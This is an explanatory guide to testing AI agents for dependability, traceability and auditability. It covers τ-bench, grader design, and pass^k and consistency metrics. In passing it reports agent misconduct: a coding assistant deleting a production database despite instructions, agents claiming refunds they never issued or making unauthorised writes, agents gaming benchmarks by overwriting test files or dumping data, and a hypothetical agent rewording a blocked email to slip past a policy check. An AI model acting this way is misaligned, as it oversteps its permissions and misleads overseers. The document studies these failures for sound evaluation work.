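# Evaluating AI agents for dependability, traceability and auditability

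## What it means to evaluate an agent rather than its output

An AI agent is a language model with the code and tools that let it act over several steps towards a goal. A chatbot that explains an airline's refund rules produces text, which a tester can mark right or wrong. An agent that handles the refund looks up the booking, cancels it and moves money, and any of those steps can go wrong even when the customer ends up with the right amount. So besides checking the final answer, the tester needs to know whether the agent would do the same thing next time (dependability), how it reached the result (traceability), and whether somebody else could check afterwards what it did (auditability).

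The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two leading developers' definitions. OpenAI emphasizes delegation, describing agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasizes control over the steps, describing systems in which large language models (LLMs) "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The definition matters for testing because a program that calls one tool needs different tests from a system that pursues a goal over fifty steps. Here, an agent is a system in which the model chooses the actions, the actions have effects outside the conversation, and later choices depend on earlier results.

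### The agent loop

Most agents work in a cycle:

1. The harness, which is the code around the model, puts together the model's input: the instructions, the conversation so far and a list of available tools.
2. The model produces either a message to the user or a tool call, a structured request such as "cancel reservation 4417".
3. The harness runs the call against the environment, meaning whatever systems the tools reach: a database, a payment service, a mailbox.
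4. The environment returns a result or an error, and its own state may change.
5. The harness adds the result to the model's input and the cycle starts again, until the model gives a final message or the harness reaches a limit on steps.

A model that only answers questions goes through step 2 once and stops.

An agent's behaviour depends on its harness as well as its model. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) adopts a six-part definition of a harness: the execution loop, a tool registry, a manager for the model's context, a store for the task's state, hooks that run at set points, and an evaluation interface. Harnesses also retry failed steps and end or escalate stalled tasks. A harness that retries a failed payment without checking whether the money already left can pay a customer twice, whichever model it uses. *AlphaDiana* (2026) therefore treats the object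 of evaluation as a "model-harness system", and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also treats a test of an agent as a test of the model and harness working together.

Agents differ most from chatbots at step 4. A reader can ignore a wrong sentence, but a wrong write (a tool call that changes something) has already happened by the time anyone reads about it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites several incidents, including one in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. Mistakes also carry forward, because the model bases each step on the result of the last one.

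As the agent runs, the harness usually writes a record of the inputs, the model's output, the tool calls and their results. Testers depend on this record for everything the final state does not show, which is awkward because the harness is part of the system under test.

### One refund, three runs

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a set of customer-service tests, includes an airline service agent that changes bookings and issues refunds. The simulated airline has 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent gets thirteen tools, six of which can write to the database, and a policy document on matters such as baggage, cancellations and refunds. A second language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent cannot see. The tools enforce some of the rules, for example by returning an error when a payment method is missing from the customer's profile.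 The agent can still break the rules that appear only in the policy document.

The conversation can take any route, but when it ends, a program checks whether the database matches the one outcome that the policy and the customer's wishes allow, and whether the agent's messages contain the facts the customer needed.

Suppose a customer asks to cancel a flight and get $240 back. The policy permits this if the agent first verifies the customer's identity. Three agents handle the request, and each cancels the reservation and refunds $240 to the original card.

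In the sound run, the agent verifies the customer's identity, reads the fare rules, states the amount, waits for a yes and issues the refund. It does the same every time the run is repeated.

In the unchecked run, the agent never verified anything. This caused no harm because the person writing happened to be the passenger. If someone with a stolen booking reference had written instead, the agent would have cancelled a stranger's flight.

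Given the same request five times, this agent succeeds once. In that run, every step is correct, including the identity check. In the other four, which nobody looked at, it refunds the wrong card, leaves the booking in place, or writes that the refund is on its way without issuing one.

All three runs pass a check of the final database. To catch both the unchecked run and the lucky one, a tester needs to read the run record and repeat the test. The record shows the skipped identity check but no fault in the lucky run, so the tester has to repeat the test to expose that one. Repetition alone would miss the unchecked run, because an agent can skip the check five times out of five and still arrive at the right refund.

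Yao and colleagues warn that a passing score may be necessary but not sufficient, since an agent might act without the explicit confirmation that the policy requires. They also introduced pass^k, the probability that all k runs of a task succeed. A sample refund test from Anthropic shows one way to catch an agent that skips a required step. The test checks that the refund went through and that the record contains certain tool calls, including "verify_identity".

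### What a correct final state can hide

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined how often real agents behave like the one in the unchecked run. It ran OpenAI's GPT-5, Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral's Mistral-Large-3 on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, four times per task. GPT-5 then acted as a model judge, a language model that labels runs, and checked every record against the policy for six kinds of violation: actions against policy, false statements about policy, false reports of data, claims to have done things the agent had not done, disregard of the customer's wishes, and unanswered questions. A run that reached the right final state but contained any of these violations was a "corrupt success".

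On the airline tasks, excluding corrupt successes lowered GPT-5's success rate from 60% to 44%, Kimi's from 48% to 30%, and Mistral's from 40% to 9%. Across both domains, between 27% and 78% of recorded successes were corrupt, depending on the model.

Those figures should be treated with caution because the method gives a misquoted rule the same weight as a forbidden refund, and false statements about policy made up between 26% and 48% of the violations in the airline cases. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, not just those of other models. The researchers did check all 131 corrupt airline successes by hand and upheld about 94% to 95% of them. But they checked only runs the judge had flagged, so this check could not reveal violations it had missed.

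*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) asks a narrower question and needs no model judge to answer it. Its 201 tasks involve email, calendars and support tickets. For each task the researchers listed the writes that the user's request authorised, and a program then computed a simple difference:

unauthorised writes = writes the agent made − writes the user authorised

The program also allows for a few routine bookkeeping writes. If a user asks to cancel one meeting in a weekly series and the agent cancels the whole series as well, the series cancellation is neither requested nor routine, so the run counts as a violation even though the agent canceled the right meeting.

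Eleven models attempted every task once, for a total of 2,211 runs. They reached the goal in 89.2% of runs, and 12.8% of those successes included an unauthorised write. The 12.8% figure overstates the problem for well-specified jobs because it includes 45 tasks in which the request is deliberately ambiguous and the agent should ask a question. Those tasks have no required end state, so every run counts as reaching the goal, and any write is a violation. On the 156 unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs still included an unauthorised write, which is a better guide to a refund agent with clear instructions.

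The comparison between models may matter more to a buyer. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 had almost the same success rate, 88.1% and 87.6%, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised writes in 7.5% of its runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%. A buyer who compared only success rates would have missed this threefold difference. Newer models have since replaced many of those tested, and the rates may have changed.

### Dependability

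Engineers worried about dependability long before language models existed. In 2004, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues set out a vocabulary for it in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, building on work that a joint committee of two engineering bodies began in 1980. The original definition of dependability is "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably ...". The alternative definition calls a system dependable if it can keep the number and severity of its failures within limits that its users can accept.

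The original definition of dependability requires trust in a system to be justified. Because all systems fail sometimes, the alternative definition has the tester ask how often and how badly a system fails, and what the people relying on it can accept. No airline would accept an agent that mishandles four out of five refunds, so that agent fails the second definition's test.

Dependability in this sense has five attributes. Agent tests cover them unevenly.

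| Attribute | Meaning in the 2004 taxonomy | For the airline agent | Coverage in current agent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Readiness for correct service | It responds whenever a customer writes | Little |
| Reliability | Continuity of correct service | The same request succeeds every time | Good, where testers repeat runs |
| Safety | No catastrophic consequences for users or surroundings | No mistake strands a planeload of passengers | Partial, through ratings of how severe violations are |
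| Integrity | No improper alterations of the system | No booking changes without authority | Partial, through checks on unauthorised writes |
| Maintainability | Ability to undergo changes and repairs | A new fare rule does not break refunds | Little; repeat tests after each update come closest |

"Integrity" here concerns the airline's systems. The integrity of a run record means, more narrowly, that nobody has changed the record since the harness wrote it.

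Rabanser and colleagues use four headings for agents: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Consistency means that the agent does the same thing under the same conditions, which is close to the older attribute of reliability. The 2004 taxonomy lists robustness as a secondary attribute, defined as dependability despite external faults. Safety is narrower than it was in 2004 and covers only how severe the agent's operational mistakes are. Predictability means that the agent's stated confidence matches its actual success, and it corresponds to none of the five older attributes.

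The regrouping leaves gaps. Rabanser and colleagues inject faults such as tool timeouts, which tests how an agent handles other systems' outages but reveals little about its own. Even so, their four headings are the parts of dependability that testers can now measure. Rabanser and colleagues measured them for 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that accuracy had risen a good deal while overall reliability had improved only slightly. They used one harness per benchmark, so a different harness might produce different results.

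Under the 2004 definitions, the unchecked run counts as a failure of dependability even though the customer got the right refund. Avižienis and colleagues treat a security policy as part of a system's specification, so breaking the policy is itself a failure. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, extend this to AI. They argue that a reliability claim needs a statement of the operating conditions, documented evidence, and a definition of failure that covers unacceptable processes as well as incorrect outcomes. They also conclude that an agent that finds its information incomplete and hands the case to a person has behaved reliably, and that a tester should score this as a success.

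### Traceability and auditability

Traceability is the ability to follow an action or result back to the inputs, instructions and components that produced it. If an airline's agent refunds $240, that figure might have come from the fare rules, the booking or the customer's own message, and the airline would want to know which. A plain run record often cannot show this, because it lists steps in order without recording which steps led to which. If the agent read the fare rules at step 4 and the customer mentioned $240 at step 6, either could be the source of the refund at step 9. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that existing records show what each step did but not what it relied on, which an investigator has to infer. A trace, in the strict sense, is a run record that also links each step to the steps it came from.

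The European Union's AI Act also requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events over their lifetime, so that they are traceable to a degree appropriate to their purpose, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The requirement takes effect on 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems under the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. An airline's refund desk would probably fall outside both groups. How much recording is enough is still debatable. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* contends that the usual log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors is not enough when people and AI share the work, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to do or check what.

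An agent is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence for someone who did not build or run it to establish what it did, whether it complied with the rules and who was responsible. Nian and colleagues illustrate the need with a company agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. Suppose the record shows the database query and the email but omits that a policy check blocked a first version, that the agent tried again with altered wording, and that a human approved the second attempt. An auditor could not tell from that record whether the email was ordinary or a successful attempt to get around the check.

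People often use neighbouring words as if they meant the same thing. A dispute at the airline helps to separate them:

- Observability is the operator's ability to see what the system is doing. A dashboard shows 400 refunds today and the tools behind each one.
- Monitoring is the watching itself. An alarm goes off when refunds pass a set limit.
- Auditing is an activity that usually comes later. Three months on, a passenger complains that the agent cancelled a flight at a stranger's request, and an examiner reconstructs the run.
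- Auditability is what makes the examiner's work possible. The record has to include the identity check and its result, and the examiner needs grounds to believe that nobody has edited it since.
- Accountability is the aim. The examiner can say whether the agent broke the rule and who answers for it.

Good observability does not guarantee auditability. A dashboard may display every prompt and tool name but omit approvals or the caller's identity, and the operator may be able to alter its entries. This is one reason Nian and colleagues score auditability on five separate dimensions. In 2004, Avižienis and colleagues defined accountability through the recorded identity of the person who performed an operation. Accountability has become harder since then because a single refund may now involve a customer, an agent, another company's tool, a payment service and a clerk who approved it.

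An agent can be dependable, traceable or auditable without being all three. It could issue correct refunds all year and keep no record of them. Another agent could fail four times in five and keep an accurate, tamper-proof record of every failure. An airline's engineers might use a database to trace every refund to its source, which is enough for fixing bugs, but if anyone on the team can edit the database, it is of little use as evidence in a legal dispute with a passenger.

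### Output evaluation and agent evaluation

Much of today's agent testing falls between the two approaches. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) argues that for agents that converse with users, the resulting state of the world has to determine correctness, but it concedes in a footnote that checking the end state overlooks how the agent reached it. The table describes the two approaches.

| | Output evaluation | Agent evaluation |
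|---|---|---|
| Unit | One answer to one prompt | One agent (model, harness and tools) over repeated runs of a task |
| Evidence | The answer itself | The final state, the run records and the spread of results across runs |
| Verdict | Right or wrong | How often it succeeds, whether it kept to the rules, and whether the evidence is good enough to say |

Output accuracy is still worth measuring. An agent that never produces the right refund needs no further study, however good its records are. Some failures lie entirely in the output. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Pan and colleagues discuss, the airline's chatbot gave wrong information about bereavement fares, and checking its answers against the fare rules was the right test for that fault. Checks on final states are also fast and inexpensive to run, and an agent can't easily pass them by claiming success. An agent may say "Your flight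 has been booked", but as Anthropic points out, the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

Checking results can even correct a test that is too strict about the steps an agent takes. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 once "failed" a flight-booking task in a successor to τ-bench by finding a loophole in the policy, which left the customer better off than the expected solution would have. It is unclear whether an airline would welcome this, and a tester who looked only for the expected steps would not have thought to ask.

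Average accuracy does not show whether an agent fails the same tasks each time. Suppose two agents each score 60% on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. One passes the same 30 tasks on every run and always fails the other 20. The other has a 60% chance of passing each task on every run. The airline can send the first agent the 30 kinds of request it handles and keep the rest for staff. It cannot divide requests this way for the second agent, which is equally likely to fail any of them.

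How much this matters depends on whether a person reviews the agent's work before it takes effect. If a clerk checks every refund before it is paid, the clerk catches many of the errors, and accuracy is a fair guide to how much work the agent saves. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, yet be unacceptable when it acts on a customer's account without review.

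## Fixing the agent, the tasks and the conditions for a pass

A tester first writes down which agent is being tested, which tasks it has to do and what counts as a pass. Otherwise nobody can reproduce a figure such as "the refund agent succeeds 60% of the time" or compare it with others.

### Naming the agent

The description should let another team rebuild the agent:

- **Model:** the dated version, the provider that serves it, and settings such as reasoning effort (how much the model works through a problem before answering).
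- **Harness:** the code version, including its retry rules and any second model that checks or summarises.
- **Prompts:** the standing instructions, the policy document and any worked examples.
- **Tool schemas:** the name, description and arguments of each tool, as the model receives them.
- **Permissions:** which tools can write, to which records, and up to what amount.
- **Memory:** what the agent keeps from earlier steps or earlier customers.
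- **Budgets and stop conditions:** limits on steps, time, money and tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and the events that end a run.

A model's name alone doesn't reliably identify what was tested. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs, and found that some providers replace the model behind an unchanged address without notice. Services that pass requests on to several providers could also serve one model at different numerical precisions under the same name. Worked examples need checking too, because one harness for τ-bench leaked test data to the agent through its examples and the team had to discard the results.

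### Why a result does not carry over

*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) changed the harness and kept the main model. Qwen3-Thinking-235B passed 58.5% of a corrected version of the airline tasks with a standard harness, and 78.2% with one that asked the customer to confirm each write, repeated the relevant rules and trimmed the old conversation. A second model did this supporting work, and replacing that model with another cut the gain from about 20 percentage points to about 10.

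An agent's token budget and reasoning effort can also affect its results. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a cybersecurity test in which performance kept rising up to 50 million tokens. But Kapoor and colleagues found that higher reasoning effort reduced accuracy in most of their comparisons. A tester therefore can't adjust an old result for a new setting.

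The test environment also affects the score. GPT-5 passed 60% of the original airline tasks in tests by Cao and colleagues, but 45.3% in tests by Cuadron and colleagues. Cao's team used GPT-4.1 to play the customer, while Cuadron's team used Claude Sonnet 4 and stopped every run at 30 turns. Neither team varied these settings one at a time, so the cause of the gap is unknown. The gap is about 15 points, more than twice the six-point difference between the best and worst of the three models that Cuadron's team compared on those tasks.

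### Ways of deciding a pass

Yao and colleagues multiply τ-bench's two checks, one on the final database and one on the agent's messages:

r = r_action × r_output

Each factor is 0 or 1, so a run has to satisfy both to pass. Other benchmarks use other graders, each of which misses different things.

| Grader | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | The agent's message contains "240" | Whether the refund happened, and whether the sentence around "240" is true |
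| Final-state check | The booking is marked as cancelled and the card has a $240 credit | Skipped steps, and damage outside the records it compares |
| Running tests | Code written by the agent passes a set of tests | Faults that no test exercises |
| Model judge | A language model reads the run and decides whether it followed the policy | Violations that the judge overlooks; it may also reject sound runs |
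| Path rules | The identity check came before the cancellation | Whether the result was right; strict rules also reject valid alternatives |

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, measured how much such blind spots can distort a score. In 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should leave the database unchanged. An agent that returns only empty responses passes all of these tasks and so scores 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o. It would score the same 38% however often a tester repeated the tasks, so it would look even better on a test of consistency.

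Answer matching has a similar flaw. A few τ-bench tasks are graded by checking for text copied from the database, so an agent that prints the whole database passes them.

Code tests can pass an agent that hasn't solved the task if the tests are incomplete or the agent can change them. SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix software bugs, has tests that miss some wrong fixes, and Zhu and colleagues report that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions are incorrect as a result. In SWE-Lancer, another programming benchmark, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without solving any tasks.

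Model judges can assess things that are hard to check with code, such as whether the agent explained a fare rule correctly, but they make mistakes. When Cao and colleagues checked 150 randomly chosen judgments by hand, they upheld 134, or 89.3%. An error rate of 11% is too high for measuring a fault that occurs in 4% of runs, unless people check the cases the judge flags and a sample of those it passes.

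Two graders can also disagree about the same run. Cao and colleagues found τ-bench cases in which a plain-language check accepted a legitimate alternative, but the database check failed it because any change counted as an error. In other cases, the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never got to act and passed by accident.

Combining graders is the sensible choice for an agent that changes records. *SABER* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents unrelated to the work of the same name above, grades each run on both the agent's actions and the project's final state.

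### When to require particular steps

A required step is justified when the policy demands it or when a later action is unsafe without it. The airline agent has to verify the customer before it opens a booking and get the customer's approval before it pays. If it does either afterwards, the harm may already have happened. The rule should cover the result of the step as well as the call, since an agent can run an identity check, receive "no match" and cancel the flight anyway.

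Most other ordering doesn't matter. Suppose a sound refund has six steps: verify the customer, open the booking, read the fare rules, state the amount, get a yes, and pay. The agent must verify the customer before opening the booking, and must do both the booking and fare rules steps before stating the amount. It can read the fare rules first, second or third, so there are three valid orders. A grader that accepts only one exact sequence fails the other two. It is better to write the rules as pairs ("verify before opening", "yes before paying") and allow any order that satisfies them.

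Exact matching suits short tasks with one right call. MultiCAT-Bench, which Lassiter and Bent describe, accepts a required tool call only if every tool and parameter matches the reference. In longer tasks, exact matching becomes a source of error. Cuadron and colleagues found two airline tasks whose answer key allowed only one order of steps although the policy allowed several, and three whose key allowed only one of several valid outcomes. In one of those three, a booking with three free bags failed because the key required zero.

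Path rules matter most around writes. Cuadron and colleagues compared runs with a successful reference and found that each extra or missing write cut the odds of passing an airline task by 87% to 96%, depending on the model. Each extra or missing read cut them by 4% to 19%. Part of this difference arises because τ-bench grades mainly on the database, which reads do not change. Only 14% to 18% of steps were writes, so a tester can cover the consequential actions with a short list of rules.

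### What faulty tasks do to the figures

Cuadron and colleagues audited the 50 airline tasks and found errors in 24. Two answer keys included compensation that the policy forbids unless the customer changes or cancels the booking. Others listed the wrong passengers, a charge for free bags or a flight cancellation the customer had not yet agreed to. Separately, 31 of the 50 customer instructions left out necessary detail.

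The researchers repaired the tasks and ran three models again with the standard harness:

| Model | Original airline tasks | Repaired tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 went from last place to first. A buyer who relied on the original tasks would have ruled out the strongest of the three.

Rabanser and colleagues instead dropped the 24 faulty tasks and compared results on the remaining 26 with results on all 50. Accuracy rose for every agent. Among the dependability measures, calibration (how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate) improved most. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark* page for the 26 tasks lists 13 agents, with an average calibration score of 0.68 out of 1 and an average accuracy of 62%. On its page for all 50 tasks, the averages are 0.54 and 44%. The leaderboard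 changes over time, so the two sets of averages may not cover exactly the same agents.

Wrong answer keys can make a well-calibrated agent look overconfident. Suppose an agent handles 90% of requests correctly and always states 90% confidence. If wrong keys fail it on 24 of the 50 tasks, its measured success rate is 0.9 × 26/50 = 46.8%, about 43 points below its stated confidence. On the 26 sound tasks, its success rate matches its stated confidence.

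Consistency did not reliably improve, and its average on the leaderboard is 0.52 on both sets. This is probably because faulty tasks can either raise or lower measured consistency. If the answer key is wrong, the agent fails every time, which counts as perfectly consistent. If the instruction is ambiguous, the simulated customer may want different things in different runs, which makes a consistent agent look inconsistent. The unchanged average therefore does not show that the faulty tasks did no harm.

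Some of the 26 remaining tasks may also be faulty. Kirgis and colleagues audited the tasks before they learned of the first audit, and found 25 faulty ones: nine conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Only 20 tasks appear on both lists, so five of the 26 tasks that passed the first audit failed the second. On the 25 tasks that Kirgis and colleagues kept, the average chance of succeeding in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

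Some disagreements are about the right answer. In one task, the customer says that staff have already approved a cancellation by phone. Cuadron and colleagues changed the answer key to say that the agent should cancel. An airline that doesn't accept such claims without proof would prefer the original key.

Better task construction can prevent some of these errors. Sierra's *benchmarking agents in collaborative real world scenarios* explains that τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, builds tasks from small actions that each leave a checkable change. But according to Cuadron and colleagues, τ²-bench kept the old airline and retail tasks along with their errors.

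### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues turned problems of this kind into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has three parts:

- **Task validity:** an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability under test. The tester clears leftover data between tasks, keeps the answers out of the agent's reach, freezes the environment, and ideally supplies a scripted solution to show that the task is solvable.
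- **Outcome validity:** the grader reports a pass if and only if the agent did the task. The items depend on the grader. A state check, for instance, should accept every valid end state and also look at records that ought to stay unchanged.
- **Reporting:** the developers publish the data and code, state known flaws and estimate their effect, and give statistical uncertainty and baselines.

The researchers applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. Some errors made agents' scores too low, and others made them too high. In OSWorld, which tests computer use, 13 of 46 browser tasks had broken because websites had changed, which understated one agent's success rate on that part by 28 points. On CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, fixes based on the checklist reduced overestimation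 by 33 points.

The checklist gives every item one point, so a benchmark can get a high total despite a flaw that invalidates its results. SWE-Lancer's writable test files counted as one failed item, but they made even a perfect score on the benchmark meaningless. The checklist works better as a list of things to fix than as a score. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) uses it this way for a benchmark of research agents. The paper goes through the checklist's three parts, describes how a separate agent computes the scores on hidden data, and names the missing human baseline as the main gap.

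### A specification for the airline agent

The example below is a completed specification for the refund agent. Its model versions and turn limit come from tests by Cuadron and colleagues, but a tester today would use newer models.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | gpt-5-2025-08-07, medium reasoning effort, called directly from OpenAI |
| Harness | τ-bench's tool-calling harness at a fixed code version; no automatic retry of writes |
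| Prompts | System prompt and airline policy, saved in full; no worked examples |
| Tools | τ-bench's thirteen tools plus an identity check; schemas saved with the prompts |
| Permissions | Writes only to the verified customer's bookings; refunds only to the original payment method |
| Memory | Current conversation only; the harness resets memory and database before each run |
| Budget and stop | The customer ends the conversation, or the run reaches 30 turns and fails; the tester counts these stops separately |
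| Simulated customer | claude-sonnet-4-20250514, with a fixed instruction for each task |
| Task A | A customer who is entitled to a refund asks to cancel a flight and get $240 back |
| Task B | A caller who cannot pass the identity check makes the same request |
| Task C | A verified customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket |
| State check | A: one booking cancelled, $240 credited to the original card, all other records unchanged. B and C: no record changed |
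| Message check | A: the agent states the amount. B and C: it refuses and gives the correct reason |
| Forbidden actions | Opening or changing a booking before a successful identity check; any write before the customer's explicit yes; a wrong amount or card; compensation outside the policy; claiming a refund that the agent did not issue |
| Records to keep | All of the above; every message, tool call, result and error, with times; the database before and after; the reason the run ended; the grader's version, input, rubric and decision |

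A run passes only if it meets all three conditions:

pass = state check × message check × no forbidden action

The tester also reports each factor separately, because an agent that refunds the wrong amount needs a different fix from one that skips the identity check. Kirgis and colleagues recommend logging the grader's input, rubric and decision because grading can go wrong. A tester who finds a faulty answer key can then regrade the old runs.

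Before testing the agent, the tester runs two simple programs through the same three tasks. A scripted correct solution should pass all three, and a program that does nothing should fail all three. Tasks B and C should leave the database unchanged, so the message check is there to make the program that does nothing fail them.

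## Measuring consistency across repeated runs

Once the agent, the tasks and the pass conditions are written down, a tester can run the same test several times and see how often the results change. The average score can stay the same even when individual results change. In *ComponentBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate software through its interface, GPT-5 mini attempted the same 278 tasks twice and passed 52.5% both times. Yet 17.3% of the tasks changed outcome, with about 24 going from pass to fail and as many from fail to pass.

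### Why identical runs differ

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the surrounding software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The same input often produces different text across runs even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable token and the text should be identical.

Rounding can make repeated runs of the same model differ. On most computers, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A server spreads each calculation over many processors and handles several users' requests together, so the order of the additions depends partly on how busy it is. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference in rounding can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that token.

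In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) compared pairs of runs token by token to find where they first differed. With the coding model DeepSWE-preview, the median pair differed by the 5th token at temperature 1 and by the 56th at temperature zero. In one pair at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B had to add a feature to Django, a web framework. Both runs began with the same 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run went straight to one file and put its change in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

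Temperature zero did not make the scores steadier either. The spread between runs was at least as large as at the recommended temperature for all six combinations of model and harness. Temperature zero also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average success rate with one harness from 31.4% to 20.4%. A tester who chooses temperature zero to get more consistent results may therefore be testing a worse agent than the one the airline will use. Many reasoning models don't offer the setting.

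Some servers can remove the rounding differences by fixing the order of the calculations. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, combined this with temperature zero for three small models on OSWorld. The share of tasks passed in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. Even with these settings, OpenCUA passed 25.9% of tasks in an average run but 18.0% in all three, so some tasks still passed in one run and failed in another. The remaining variation presumably comes from the environment, for example a window that opens a moment later. In τ-bench, the simulated customer may also word its replies differently each time.

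### pass@k and pass^k

Suppose an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times. The tester wants to know two probabilities: that at least one of k runs succeeds (pass@k), and that all k succeed (pass^k). The standard estimates are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero if b is larger than a. Of all the possible groups of k runs from the n, pass^k is the share in which every run succeeded, and pass@k is the share with at least one success. The tester calculates each metric for each task and then averages it over tasks.

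There are 120 ways to choose a group of three from 10 runs of the refund agent. If 6 of the 10 runs succeed, 20 of those groups contain only successes, so pass^3 is 20/120, or 17%. Another 4 groups contain only failures, so pass@3 is 116/120, or 97%. With k = 1, both formulas give the ordinary success rate, 60%.

pass@k suits work that somebody can check and repeat at little cost, such as a code change that has to get through a set of tests. A refund to the wrong card has already happened when the second attempt begins, so pass^k is the better measure for the airline. It is the chance that k customers with the same request all get the right treatment.

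As Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, raising the observed success rate to the power k overstates pass^k on average, because a lucky set of runs raises the result by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it. For example, an agent that succeeds half the time has a true pass^5 of 0.5⁵, or 3.1%, but a tester who estimated it this way from five runs would get 11% on average.

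### Two agents with the same average

Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks five times. Agent A passes six tasks every time and never passes the other four. Agent B passes every task in three runs out of five.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 60% | 60% |
| pass@5 | 0.6 | 1 |
| pass^5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |

The last row uses a measure from Rabanser and colleagues. If p is the share of runs in which a task succeeds,

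outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if all its runs end the same way and 0 if half succeed and half fail. The variance of a pass-or-fail result with success rate p is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives the score, (2p − 1)². For agent B, p is 0.6, so the score is 0.2², or 0.04. Rabanser and colleagues corrected this calculation after an early preprint, so scores from different versions may not be comparable.

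Agent B may still be able to succeed five times in a row, even though its estimated pass^5 is 0. If its true success rate is 60%, it will do so 7.8% of the time. With five runs, the estimate of pass^5 for a single task can only be 0 or 1, and it becomes informative when averaged over many tasks.

An agent that fails every task in every run also gets an outcome consistency of 1, so the score is useless without the success rate. pass^k doesn't have this problem, because only successes count towards it.

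### How five runs flatter an erratic agent

An agent that succeeds exactly half the time should get an outcome consistency of 0. With five runs it can't, because five runs never split evenly:

| Successes in five runs | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 2/32 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 10/32 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 20/32 | 0.04 |

The expected score is (2 × 1 + 10 × 0.36 + 20 × 0.04) / 32 = 0.2. In general, with K runs per task,

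expected score = (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K

where p is now the true success rate. The second term is the flattery. It is largest for the most erratic agents and shrinks as the tester adds runs, to 0.1 with ten and 0.05 with twenty. It also means that agent B is tidier than a real agent would be. Real agents with a true rate of 60% on every task would average about 0.23 over five runs, instead of 0.04.

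A tester can remove the bias by replacing the average score S with (K × S − 1)/(K − 1). With five runs, a score of 0.2 becomes 0. The corrected score can be slightly negative when there are few tasks, but this is harmless. Most importantly, uncorrected scores are comparable only when they use the same number of runs.

### Consistency of steps and cost

Two successful runs can take different routes, which makes the agent harder to audit. Rabanser and colleagues measure this in two ways.

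The first compares how often each type of action occurs. If P and Q are the shares of each action type in two runs, and M is the average of the two, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The divergence between two runs is 0 if they have the same mix of actions and 1 if they share no action types. Consistency is 1 minus the average divergence over all pairs of runs. Five runs give ten pairs.

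The second measure compares the order of actions. It counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other (the edit distance), divides this count by the length of the longer sequence, and again subtracts the average from 1.

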